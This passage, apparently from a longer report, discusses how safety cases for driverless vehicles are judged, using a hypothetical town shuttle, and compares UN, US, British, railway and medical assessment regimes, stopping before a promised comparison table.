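The shuttle's safety case fails at the logical stage. Its four items of evidence do not entail a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and several significant doubts remain. The company has not accounted for 34 track runs, in 3 of which the shuttle may have hit the dummy. It has not ruled out that the two interventions were failures. It has no road results from busy times at the school, and it has not shown that its simulator reproduces any real failure.

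The verdict would be the same if the company resolved some of these doubts in its favour. Replays might show that the shuttle would have stopped in time in both interventions, and a jammed cable might explain the 3 track runs. Even then, the road results would support only 1 in 1,000, and neither the unvalidated simulations nor the brake certificate could supply the missing evidence.

The assessor should therefore reject the case for running the shuttle without a safety driver. She does not need to give a confidence figure, and giving one would be unwise. If she said 70%, the discussion would turn to how the company could reach 80% instead of what the case is missing. The company needs either a long road test of one software version, covering the school and the hours after dark, or a simulator that has reproduced real failures. It also needs an argument about setting off from stops.

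The company could submit a separate case for continuing to run with safety drivers. Its top claim would be about the shuttle and driver together, and the two interventions would count in its favour, because both times the driver took over and nobody was hit. Two successes are very little evidence of how reliably a driver will step in, so that case would need its own tests of how quickly drivers react, including when nothing has happened for hours.

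## Recording the decision and reopening it when the system changes

The assessor recommends refusing the shuttle company permission to run without a safety driver, but the town that licenses the route makes the decision. The town should record its reasons in enough detail for a stranger to check them. The company will keep changing its software, and after each change somebody will have to work out which reasons still hold.

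### Five possible decisions

- *Accept.* The evidence supports every critical claim, no significant doubt remains, and the minor doubts are manageable.
- *Accept for a narrower use.* The evidence is good enough for some conditions but not others, and the operator can enforce the limit. A daylight-only permission makes sense if the shuttles cannot leave the depot after dark.
- *Accept with conditions and dates.* Nobody would be in danger if the outstanding work stayed undone until the date. Correcting the units in some track reports qualifies, but testing whether the shuttle stops for children does not.
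- *Return for more evidence.* The argument is sound and nothing contradicts the claim, but there is too little evidence. The assessor lists what is missing.
- *Refuse.* The argument lacks a necessary part, the evidence counts against the claim, or the developer has withheld records. The company has to rework the case, not just add to it.

Conditions are the easiest of these to abuse, because a launch date makes it tempting to accept a promise of proof when the proof is missing. Each condition needs an owner, a date and a consequence if it isn't met. The simplest is that the permission lapses unless the town confirms that the company has met the condition.

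### Grading the findings

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/763* (2018), which covers safety certificates for European train operators, prevents an applicant from offsetting a serious finding with good results elsewhere. Assessors sort issues into numbered types, and the certifying body may not issue a certificate while a type 4 issue is unresolved. Several type 3 issues can together amount to a type 4. The certifying body can issue a restricted certificate if the restriction deals with the type 4 issue, and it can leave residual concerns for later supervision.

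The EU railway agency ERA's *Harmonised template for the AsBo safety assessment report* (2023) grades issues as "blocking", which prevent a positive report, or "non-blocking", which do not. Assessors must justify calling an issue non-blocking, which is sensible because pressure from a developer is usually towards that grade.

The shuttle has not been tested with a child behind a van, and this is a blocking issue. It should stay blocking until the company produces evidence, changes the shuttle or accepts a restriction that removes the danger. Resolving ten other findings is no reason to downgrade it.

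### What a later reader needs

ERA designed its template so that other authorities could rely on an assessor's report without repeating her checks. The report gives its version history, scope, exclusions, assumptions, the documents used, and the samples the assessor chose to examine closely and why. It also states when the developer hired her and, if she only read documents, why she did not interview anyone.

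A list of documents examined can expose a careless review. QinetiQ signed off the work on the Nimrod without reading any of BAE's reports, and it would have struggled to hide this if it had been required to list what it read.

The record also needs to include any dissent, the declared conflicts of interest and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk. A short record for the shuttle might look like this.

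| Entry | Record for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused: running on the fixed route without a safety driver |
| Version | Safety case 3.0, driving software 5.2, six shuttles with identical sensors and brake controllers |
| Blocking findings | No argument about setting off from stops; no test outside simulation of a child stepping out from behind a van; no road results from busy times at the school; two interventions not ruled out as failures; 34 track runs unexplained; simulator not validated |
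| Examined | All 600 track reports, the logs of 3,000 road encounters and the brake certificate; 60 track tests repeated |
| Not examined | Labels on the training images, cybersecurity, depot maintenance |
| Residual doubts | Recordings of 5 ordinary encounters lost; wrong pressure unit in some track reports |
| Dissent | One reviewer would have returned the case for more evidence, because about 45 days of clean driving could supply the missing encounters. The lead assessor replied that driving would not repair the argument about stops |
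| Conflicts declared | A sensor specialist once advised the company on an unrelated vehicle and had no say in the finding |
| Remaining risk | Nobody accepted it, because the town refused permission. The town's transport director signed the refusal |

The "not examined" entry is the easiest to leave out, but if a shuttle later hits someone in a dark coat, investigators will want to know that nobody checked the labels.

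### What reopens a decision

Suppose the company repairs the case and the town accepts the claim of 1 in 10,000. That acceptance covers the system and conditions in the record, so the town should reopen its decision after a software update or when a new street is added. Under the Commission's regulation, a train operator must report any plan to extend its area of operation or substantially change the type or extent of its operations. If the certifying body agrees that a change is not substantial, it still records that decision in writing. Without such records, nobody can tell how much a series of small changes has altered the system.

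An incident can reopen the decision if it is part of a rising trend or reveals a hazard that the argument left out. For example, one failure to yield in 10,000 encounters is within the claimed rate. But if it happened because a reflection in a shop window confused the cameras, and no hazard log lists reflections, the argument needs revision whatever the rate.

Field data can undermine the claim even when nobody has changed the shuttle. Suppose the shuttle fails to yield in 1 of 50,000 encounters by day and 1 of 2,000 after dark. If a tenth of encounters happen after dark, the overall rate is about 1 in 14,700, which meets the claim. If a new cinema raises that share to 30%, the rate becomes about 1 in 6,100. The safety case should give the assumed range for the share of night encounters, and the town should reopen its decision when the share leaves that range.

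### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 requires developers to watch for such problems with safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) explains that an indicator compares a measured quantity with a threshold, and the result supports or falsifies a particular claim in the safety case. Ride smoothness is not a safety indicator if no safety claim depends on it. The share of pedestrians that one camera misses becomes an indicator only when somebody has worked out how large that share can be, given the other sensors, before the claim is false.

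Lagging indicators count failures or harm that have already happened, while leading indicators count earlier warning signs. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone.

The shuttle company should investigate every failure to yield, but the count of failures is too slow to serve as the main alarm. Six shuttles that each meet 100 pedestrians a day have 18,000 encounters in 30 days. At the claimed rate of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters, they would fail to yield 1.8 times on average. Suppose the lagging indicator has a threshold of five failures in 30 days. A fleet at the claimed rate would reach it in about 4% of 30-day periods, so false alarms would be rare. But a fleet that failed twice as often would reach it in only 29% of them, and by then five people would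 have been in danger.

A leading indicator could count late detections, in which the shuttle is less than three seconds away when it first detects a pedestrian in its path. Suppose the safety case assumes that at most 1 in 200 encounters involves a late detection. The fleet has 4,200 encounters a week, so it should average no more than 21 late detections. If 32 or more in a week set off an alarm, a fleet at the assumed maximum rate would set it off in about 1.5% of weeks, and a fleet at double that rate in about 95%. These figures assume that late detections are independent, but heavy rain could cause many in the same week and set off a false alarm.

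This indicator has a serious flaw because it misses any pedestrian the shuttle never detects. The shuttle's log would then contain neither a late detection nor an encounter. Ratiu and colleagues warn more generally that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. Cameras fixed at two of the crossings would give an independent count of people the shuttle missed. Ratiu and colleagues also propose checking the indicators themselves. If losses occur and no lower-level indicator gave a warning, the company needs better indicators.

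The company and the town should agree beforehand on the response to each alarm. Ratiu and colleagues list responses that include lower speeds, closed areas and, at the extreme, grounding the fleet. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* assigns public authorities the lead in setting safety targets and thresholds, which keeps the manufacturer from choosing the standard it must meet.

Some researchers want to use measurements to update the safety case. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use them to revise the risk assessment for autonomous taxiing in aviation. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses them to recalculate confidence in a claim. These calculations can help a company decide what to investigate, but a high overall score does not justify ignoring an indicator that has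 crossed its threshold.

### Waymo's readiness review

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company reviews its system before deploying safety-relevant software updates, entering new areas or introducing a new vehicle platform. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve acceptance criteria.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
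| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks, and the risk from those that have not |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference such as a model of an attentive driver |
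| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded vehicles |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of, and performance in, situations that could cause serious injury |
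| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible harm |
| Risk management | Risks from missing or inadequate requirements, with deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | Monitoring in service, including the ability to suspend it |

A Safety Board approves the targets before each evaluation cycle. Each method has an owner who reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the board decides whether and how to deploy the release. It can limit the driving conditions, introduce the software in phases, cap the fleet's mileage and divide that mileage among cities. If the predictions are wrong, a mileage cap limits how many people the error can affect.

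Waymo differs from the railways in how it treats a serious finding. Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion formally takes priority over the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. Without a fixed priority, experts can discount a noisy measurement, but they could also let good results elsewhere offset a bad result for pedestrians. The paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders can't check whether this has happened. All three levels of decision-makers are also inside the company, so a public authority that relied on the review would need its own minimum for each critical claim.

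Waymo's safety case, unlike the readiness review, is meant to show that the company's methods and governance will keep producing acceptably safe releases. Schnelle and colleagues describe the credibility scoring that Waymo uses to grade the support for such claims. An assessor who accepts the safety case has accepted Waymo's way of approving releases, but has not examined the releases later approved that way.

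### Frequent releases and inherited conclusions

Waymo's review combines data on the new configuration with earlier data that is still relevant to its behaviour. Collecting all the data again would waste good evidence, but somebody has to decide which earlier data is still relevant. A reviewer who has approved ten releases and has three days to review the eleventh will be tempted to assume that all the earlier data still applies.

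Small losses can then accumulate. Suppose the accepted shuttle fails in 1 of 20,000 encounters and each release fails 5% more often than the one before. No practical test would reveal a 5% difference, so every reviewer could honestly report that the new version was about as good as the last. But the fifteenth release would fail more often than the claimed 1 in 10,000. Reviewers should compare each release with both its predecessor and the version the town accepted.

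Frequent retraining also leaves too little time to test each version. In two weeks, the six shuttles have 8,400 encounters, and even if all are clean, they support a bound of only about 1 in 2,800. Supporting a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 50 days of clean encounters. A company that releases a retrained model every two weeks can't support the claim with road results from the current version alone. It has to release less often or justify using evidence from earlier versions.

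*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026), published by the engineering society SAE, presents a three-stage method that Wagner has used on several developers' cases as they refined them. The assessor traces the argument to cases that experts have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, and uses a structured process to judge the quality of the evidence. Tracing saves time and can reveal omissions, but it cannot reveal a gap that the reviewed case shares. If that case had no claim about setting off from a stop, the shuttle's argument could match it perfectly and still be incomplete.

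Wagner has an interest in this approach because he and a colleague at Edge Case Research presented the model case (Wagner and Carlan, 2024, *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*). One of the company's customers, the self-driving truck maker Torc, requires a third party to endorse its safety case before driverless deployment. FreightWaves' *Torc partners with EdgeCase to develop comprehensive driverless safety case* reports that Edge Case both helps Torc with the case and conducts independent assessments of it. Koopman's objection to combining preparation and assessment applies here, so an endorsement from a firm that had only assessed the case would be stronger evidence.

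### A proportionate re-review

Torc's engineers ask which parts of the safety case a change affects, which evidence needs updating and whether the assumptions still hold. The answers should determine the size of the review. For the shuttle, three changes would need very different amounts of work:

1. *A new message on the passenger screen.* The company shows that the screen cannot affect the driving software. The assessor checks this and records that no further review is necessary.
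2. *A revised brake controller.* The company repeats the braking tests and obtains a certificate for the new revision. Evidence about detecting pedestrians carries over if the driving software is the same, but evidence about stopping does not.
3. *A retrained perception model.* The company replaces the evidence about detection, validates the simulator again and returns to safety drivers while it collects road results. It also reconsiders the indicators, as UL 4600 requires in the safety analysis of an update, because the new model may fail in ways the old ones don't measure.

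ERA allows a shorter report for a bug fix if the same assessor has already produced a full one. She still has to check that the fix does not harm the unmodified parts, and she supplies both reports so that readers can see what she relied on.

Software can do some of the repeated work. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests rerunning automated checks where this takes little effort and keeping manual review for complex or high-impact claims. Other tools follow recorded links from a changed component to the claims that depend on it, although *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) notes that one such method needs people to remove false alarms. Missing links are more dangerous than false alarms, because the tool leaves an affected claim off its list and the reviewer may never look at it.

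So the town should also order a full review at fixed intervals, perhaps once a year, even if every change has seemed small. A different assessor should lead it, starting from the case the town originally accepted and a list of every change since, including those earlier reviewers judged too small to examine.

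## How vehicles, railways and medical systems are judged

In the shuttle example, the town appoints the assessor, collects her fee in advance and makes the decision. Few real regimes give all three tasks to a public body. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, European railway companies usually hire their own assessors, and the clinician who signs the safety case for an English hospital's software may work for the company that sells it. Such arrangements would affect whether anyone found the gaps in the shuttle's case, and whether finding them stopped the launch.

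### What the UN rules on automated driving require

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments agree on vehicle standards, approved the first worldwide rules for self-driving vehicles. The rules consist of two texts with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, used by the EU, Japan, South Korea and others, under which countries recognise each other's approvals of vehicle types. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the latter regulation as a non-binding template that each country may choose to write into its own law.

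Regulation 185 will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, about a month after the vote.

Both texts cover vehicles that perform the whole driving task under stated conditions, including cars that later hand control back to a driver. The manufacturer must run a safety management system from development through to service, with internal and external audits, and test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on the road. It must also install a data recorder and report dangerous events once the vehicle is in use. The safety case brings the results together. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's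 analysis of the draft, it must contain claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk.

The manufacturer must also describe the conditions the system is designed for, such as road types, speed limits, weather, light and other road users. The shuttle company would have had to list evening services and busy times at the school, which would have made the missing road results easier to notice.

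Neither text sets a tolerable failure rate, so an assessor has to get that figure from somewhere else, as under UL 4600. The system has to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and its driving must not cause collisions. A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the Forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. (The session report is in *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.)

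The ban on causing collisions is difficult to use as a test. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, objects that the ban ignores blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of stopping. No number of collision-free trials could prove that a vehicle will never cause a collision. In practice, an assessor would have to judge whether the remaining risk is unreasonable, which is the standard the Alliance prefers.

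The Alliance and Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that wants stricter oversight, both criticise the comparison with a human driver. The Alliance says that researchers are still working out how to measure such a driver, and recommends criteria based on specific traffic scenarios. Consumer Reports considers the comparison insufficient without objective criteria. They disagree about who should check the result. The Alliance argues that judging a manufacturer's processes depends on the people involved, and that third-party review does not remove this subjectivity. Consumer Reports fears that without independent assessment, safety cases will become "unreviewed self-attestations".

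The Alliance is right that an outside assessor's opinion is still subjective. But the assessor's incentives also matter, as they did in Gujarat, and an assessor with no stake in the launch has less reason to lean towards approval.

### Who assesses a vehicle under the UN rules

Under Regulation 185, the approval authority reviews the safety case and evaluates the test environments and the evidence. Sidley notes that the authority may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. The global technical regulation gives this role to a "designated assessor", which each country can define for itself.

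This is stronger than a private audit because a public authority makes the decision and can refuse. But a manufacturer can choose which country's authority to approach, and the approval then counts in the others. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competencies of approval authorities would also cover those that only receive another authority's approval. Britain's representative replied that it covers only the authority that grants the approval. A single authority with too few specialists could therefore admit a vehicle to many countries. An authority that earns fees from applications also has some reason to avoid being known as the strictest.

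A guidance document will help assessors with the structure of a safety case, the credibility of simulations, confirmatory tests and in-service reports. It explains the requirements without adding new ones. The Forum received a version in November 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for possible adoption. Regulation 185 may therefore take effect a month or more before the guidance is adopted.

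In September 2026, Britain submitted a list of inconsistencies between the text's requirements and its section on assessing them, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Some requirements have no corresponding assessment provision, and vice versa. Britain asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. Until this is resolved, two competent authorities could check different things in the same safety case.

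Simulation receives more detailed treatment. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) describes an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Under it, the shuttle company would have had to disclose that its simulator had never reproduced a real failure. The Alliance complains that the simulation requirements are too prescriptive, extending in some cases to the qualifications of individual staff. Staff competence matters as backing evidence, but an assessor would learn more from checking a simulator against real failures than from checking its operators' qualifications.

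Once vehicles are in service, manufacturers report critical events quickly and broader trends periodically. The Alliance thinks the reporting thresholds are too broad. An injury that needs "medical attention" could include one treated with a bandage from a pharmacy, and a vehicle could need a tow after a minor impact that damages a sensor. Consumer Reports wants American reports to include the miles driven, because a crash rate can't be calculated from the number of crashes alone. Both points are sound, and recording severity and mileage would address them while keeping the minor events that may give early warning.

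### Learned driving systems under the UN rules

Some developers now use a single AI model for the entire driving task, from the camera image to the decision to brake. Japan told the drafting group in October 2026 that these "end-to-end" systems can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps. It also said that it is difficult to see how they reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed listing the issues, then discussing possible requirements, and then amending the rules.

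An end-to-end system would also change the structure of the argument. The shuttle's case has separate claims for detecting a pedestrian and deciding to brake. If one model does both and produces no intermediate result that anyone can check, the company can't measure the failure rate of each stage. It has to support a claim about the combined behaviour, mostly with tests of the whole vehicle.

The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI through the manufacturer's processes for handling data, validating models and controlling changes. This would save a great deal of work by avoiding separate AI tests for each product and a new approval for each model update. However, a well-run retraining process can still produce a worse model.

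Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency have raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. A supplier could have a system assessed once and sell it to several carmakers. They also list drawbacks: the requirements are hard to divide, a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and legal responsibility could become unclear. An assessor would also have to ask whether evidence from one vehicle applies to another, since the same software may detect less on a bus than on a car if the cameras are at a different height.

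A new workshop on how to apply the rules, chaired by Canada, France and Japan, first met on 15 October 2026. The TÜV Association, which represents inspection companies, and OICA, which represents carmakers, provide its secretariat. Both know the practical problems well, but they also have a commercial interest in how authorities interpret words such as "sufficient", so it matters that governments lead the workshop.

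### The American AV STEP proposal

The United States has no equivalent of the European approval authority. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects afterwards. These standards set no performance requirements for automated driving. If the shuttle met the ordinary vehicle standards and the state allowed it, the company could generally run it without showing NHTSA a safety case.

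NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), usually called AV STEP and published on 15 January 2025, proposed a voluntary programme to change this. The programme would have been open to developers who needed an exemption from a vehicle standard, for example because their vehicle had no steering wheel, and to those who could already operate lawfully. Step 1 was for vehicles with a trained person ready to intervene, and Step 2 was for vehicles without one. Participants would have sent NHTSA regular reports and notified it of certain events, and the agency planned to publish much of this information.

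Each application had to include an assessment of the developer's safety case by an independent body with specialised expertise. The assessor would examine technical, organisational and operational questions and whether the developer conformed to industry standards. NHTSA would then use the findings to set the terms for taking part.

NHTSA wrote that admission to the programme "would not be an assurance of safety" or a validation of the technology. Existing tests, it said, could not conclusively determine whether an automated driving system was safe, but it thought an assessment would help it judge the rigour of the engineering. The programme was therefore partly a way to gather data for future performance standards.

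To address conflicts of interest, the proposal required an independent assessor and what NHTSA called "reliability and credibility disclosures". These disclosures would have helped the agency discount a report from a firm that depended heavily on the applicant. But the applicant still had to obtain the assessment and so could choose the assessor, whereas the new arrangement in Gujarat took that choice away from the plants.

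Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which expected the programme's reporting burden to outweigh the benefit for most applicants. The ACES Mobility Coalition complained that the programme would add operating restrictions without meaningfully improving safety. The National Safety Council, a safety organisation, wanted the programme to be compulsory, arguing that unproven technology should not be on unpredictable public roads. Commenters also disagreed about whether the federal government or the states should be in charge, and raised concerns about the independent assessor, an "essential element" of the programme's design.

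NHTSA withdrew the proposal in the last week of June 2026, within days of the UN vote. In its official notice, it cited a new evaluation, the comments and progress on other initiatives. Crowell says the main reason was that NHTSA had wanted to oversee a substantial share of automated driving but now expected only "minimal" participation. NHTSA pointed to faster exemptions and simpler crash reporting as other ways to reach its goals.

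That prediction was probably correct, because a developer who could already operate lawfully had little to gain from an outside assessment and more public reporting. Low participation is an argument against a voluntary programme, but it does not show whether independent assessment improves safety. The National Safety Council's proposal to make participation compulsory would also have dealt with low participation. Faster exemptions do not replace the outside assessment that was lost, because they help developers to deploy vehicles without giving an outsider any new reason to read the safety case.

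Safety cases may return to American policy in a weaker form. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a year-long comment period on new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that once the Forum has established a global regulation, countries are expected to start their own process for incorporating it or give written reasons if they cannot. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its own rules, though the text may still influence what American regulators regard as credible evidence.

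### TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo

Without a federal assessor, a developer can hire a private one. In 2025, the inspection company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme. In its announcement, Waymo described the audit as independent and rigorous. Readers of the announcement could easily miss that TÜV SÜD examined Waymo's processes for managing and assessing its safety case. The audit covered how staff create claims, identify evidence and put the whole process into practice.

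The auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed Waymo staff to check that they applied the policies consistently. They compared their findings with a best practice for assessing safety cases from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard on the structure and contents of an assurance case. The AVSC best practice includes assessing whether evidence supports the claims. Waymo reports that its programme followed all the AVSC guidance and satisfied the ISO standard.

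So the audit judged the programme, and Waymo's announcement does not say that TÜV SÜD found the vehicles safe enough. An organisation can have a sound procedure for linking claims to evidence and still have too little evidence for an important claim. The shuttle company could have done well in a similar audit even if both interventions were failures.

The audit does help an assessor who later judges the safety case itself. If outsiders have confirmed that staff follow the evidence procedure, she has more reason to trust the records and can spend her time on the claims. TÜV SÜD also did more than check paperwork. It interviewed people about what they did, which corresponds to Waymo's own distinction between specifying a process and applying it.

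The audit's independence is harder to judge because the announcement does not mention the fee, who chose the auditor or what would have happened after a negative finding. The benchmark also came from developers, since AVSC is an industry group. None of this shows that the finding was wrong. Readers would learn more from TÜV SÜD's own report, including the claims it sampled and any weaknesses it found, than from the audited company's summary.

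TÜV SÜD separately audited the remote staff who give Waymo's vehicles extra information in unusual situations. The audit included a site visit of several days and compared training and working practices with another AVSC best practice. This audit, too, assessed how Waymo runs a programme, so its result does not show how often remote advice leads to a dangerous manoeuvre.

### Britain's safety principles

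Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State decides whether to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves. Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that this company submit a safety case.

The Act requires a published statement of safety principles to guide these decisions. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall with them than without. The wording is very close to the UN rules and raises the same measurement problem. In summer 2025, the Department for Transport asked for evidence on how to write the principles and planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

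The two aims can conflict, because roads can become safer on average but more dangerous for a small group such as wheelchair users. The principles will be more useful to an assessor if they specify whether an average improvement in safety is enough.

The Act's treatment of dishonesty deserves attention in other fields. The Act makes it a criminal offence for the responsible company to give false safety information or withhold it, and the offence is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. The shuttle company's 34 missing track runs show why this could help. An assessor can ask for a complete log, but a manager who faces prosecution for hiding failures has a much stronger reason to supply one. The threat works less well against honest bias, because engineers who sincerely blamed a jammed cable would not think they were hiding anything.

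### Independent assessors on the railways

Railways have used independent assessors for much longer. The European standard EN 50129 (2018) covers safety-related electronic systems for signalling, such as equipment that stops two trains from entering the same section of track. The supplier's safety case defines the system, reports on quality and safety management, gives the technical argument, refers to related safety cases and ends with a conclusion. An independent safety assessor then examines it before the safety authority decides whether to accept it.

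The assessor must be independent of the people who design, verify and manage the project. European signalling standards have long allowed her to belong to the supplier's organisation if the safety authority agrees, she is separate from the project team, and she reports directly to the authority. Reporting directly is a good protection because it stops her managers from quietly rewriting or shelving her findings, though they can still influence her pay and promotion.

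EN 50129 also separates safety cases for a generic product, a generic application and a specific application. A supplier might show once that a signalling computer works, then that it suits a type of junction, and then that engineers have configured it correctly for one station. This lets the assessor reuse earlier work without assuming that it covers local conditions. A shuttle company that moved to a second town could use the same division, keeping its case for the brakes but making a new one for the school crossing.

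A separate EU law, the common safety method for risk assessment (Regulation 402/2013), covers changes to the railway more generally. The company proposing a change first decides whether it is significant, considering factors such as the consequences of failure, novelty, complexity and how easily the company could reverse it. If the change is significant, the company normally appoints an accredited or officially recognised assessment body. The company can show that a risk is acceptable by following an established code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly.

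The assessment body checks both how the company applied this process and whether the results are suitable. Its report does not bind the company, which decides how to take the conclusions into account and must justify in writing any part it rejects. The company then declares that the identified hazards are under control. New vehicles and some other systems also need authorisation from a public authority.

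Requiring a company to give written reasons for overruling its assessor is a weaker safeguard than a veto, but an insurer, a regulator or a court can later examine those reasons. Under such a rule, the shuttle company could have overruled its assessor only by explaining why nobody needed to test how the shuttle responds to a child stepping out from behind a van. However, a company may avoid the assessment body altogether if it judges its change insignificant.

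The common safety method sets numerical limits for technical systems, which the UN vehicle rules do not. When a company estimates risk explicitly, it need not reduce the risk further if a failure that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident with many deaths occurs no more than once in a billion operating hours. For a failure that could directly kill at least one person but affects very few, the limit is once in 10 million hours. An assessor can therefore tell a company, before any results come in, what it has to demonstrate. As with aircraft, testing alone can't establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours, so the case has to rely mainly on design, analysis and redundancy.

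These methods suit systems whose designers can list the ways the system can fail. EN 50128, the railway software standard until 2023, classed AI-based fault correction as "not recommended" for safety-related software. The common safety method has no special route for machine learning, and comparison with an existing system helps little when no similar learned system is in service. The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for trains and type-approved road vehicles to their own sector laws. A company that wants to use cameras and a neural network to detect people on the track therefore has to justify its evidence largely from first principles.

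### Assurance cases for infusion pumps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turned to assurance cases after repeated problems with infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs to patients at a controlled rate. Between 2005 and 2009, it received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps, and manufacturers issued 87 recalls. The causes included software faults, confusing controls and mechanical failures. In guidance completed in December 2014, the FDA recommends that manufacturers organise their safety evidence as an assurance case when they apply to sell a new or changed pump.

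A case that the pump will not deliver a dangerous overdose would cover hazards such as software errors, mechanical failures, wrongly entered doses and free flow of the drug when somebody removes the tube. Motor tests support the claim about mechanical failure, but the company needs to watch nurses use the pump to support a claim about wrongly entered doses.

The FDA's own staff read the case, and the agency decides. The manufacturer pays an application fee that does not depend on the result. This comes closest to the arrangement in the shuttle example, with the important difference that for most pumps, the manufacturer has to show only that the device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The comparison makes a threshold easier to find, but it can also pass on the older device's weaknesses, and it gives little guidance for something truly new.

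The FDA has not extended the assurance case to all medical devices that use AI. Its December 2024 guidance addresses changes to such devices through a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and which results are acceptable. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Draft guidance from January 2025 gives broader advice on what developers of AI-enabled devices should submit.

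A plan of this kind sets the threshold before anyone sees the results, and it works best for narrow changes. A company could plan to retrain a model on images from a new scanner and specify the minimum accuracy for each patient group. It could not sensibly get advance permission for improvements without describing their effects. The shuttle's town could use a similar plan for small updates, provided that they did not gradually make the vehicle too different from the version the town accepted.

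### The NHS clinical safety case

England has a separate safety case requirement for health software, including software that controls no device. Such software can still harm patients, for example if an electronic record shows the wrong allergy or an appointment system loses an urgent referral. Two standards published in 2018 apply. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the hospital or other organisation that puts the software into use.

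Both organisations keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report. Each must also appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician with suitable experience and knowledge of risk management. The officer oversees the work and approves the report. There is no general requirement for an outside assessor or a public authority to accept the case.

The manufacturer's officer may therefore be approving the safety case for her own employer's product. By Koopman's test of independence, a salary alone might be tolerable, but a bonus for a successful launch would not. Her professional registration gives her some protection, because she risks her career if she approves something she knows to be dangerous. That risk also gives her a good reason to refuse that a manager can understand.

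The second safety case partly makes up for the lack of an outside assessor. The hospital's officer works for a different organisation, knows the local wards and can reject the manufacturer's assumptions. If a manufacturer assumes that a nurse will check every automated warning, but the ward has one nurse for 20 patients at night, only the hospital is likely to notice the problem. However, the hospital may already have signed the contract when its officer begins work, and she depends on the manufacturer for most of the technical evidence.

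The NHS also applies the 2018 standards to the language models now entering clinics, although the standards predate them. In April 2025, NHS England issued guidance on ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. It expects suppliers and the organisations using these tools to meet the two standards and to consider errors such as invented content. A scribe's hazard log might include a symptom that the patient never mentioned or a "not" missing from "not allergic to penicillin".

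The usual safeguard is for a clinician to read the draft note before saving it, but the safety case needs evidence that clinicians catch errors this way. If a scribing tool makes a serious error in 1 of 500 notes and clinicians catch 90% of these errors, 1 in 5,000 notes still enters the record with one. A practice with 50,000 consultations a year would have about 10 such notes a year. Clinicians may also catch fewer errors as they come to trust the tool, so a safety officer should measure the share they catch again after several months of use.

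### The regimes side by side

The table shows who has power over the assessor and what she is asked to judge. The entry for AV STEP describes the withdrawn proposal.

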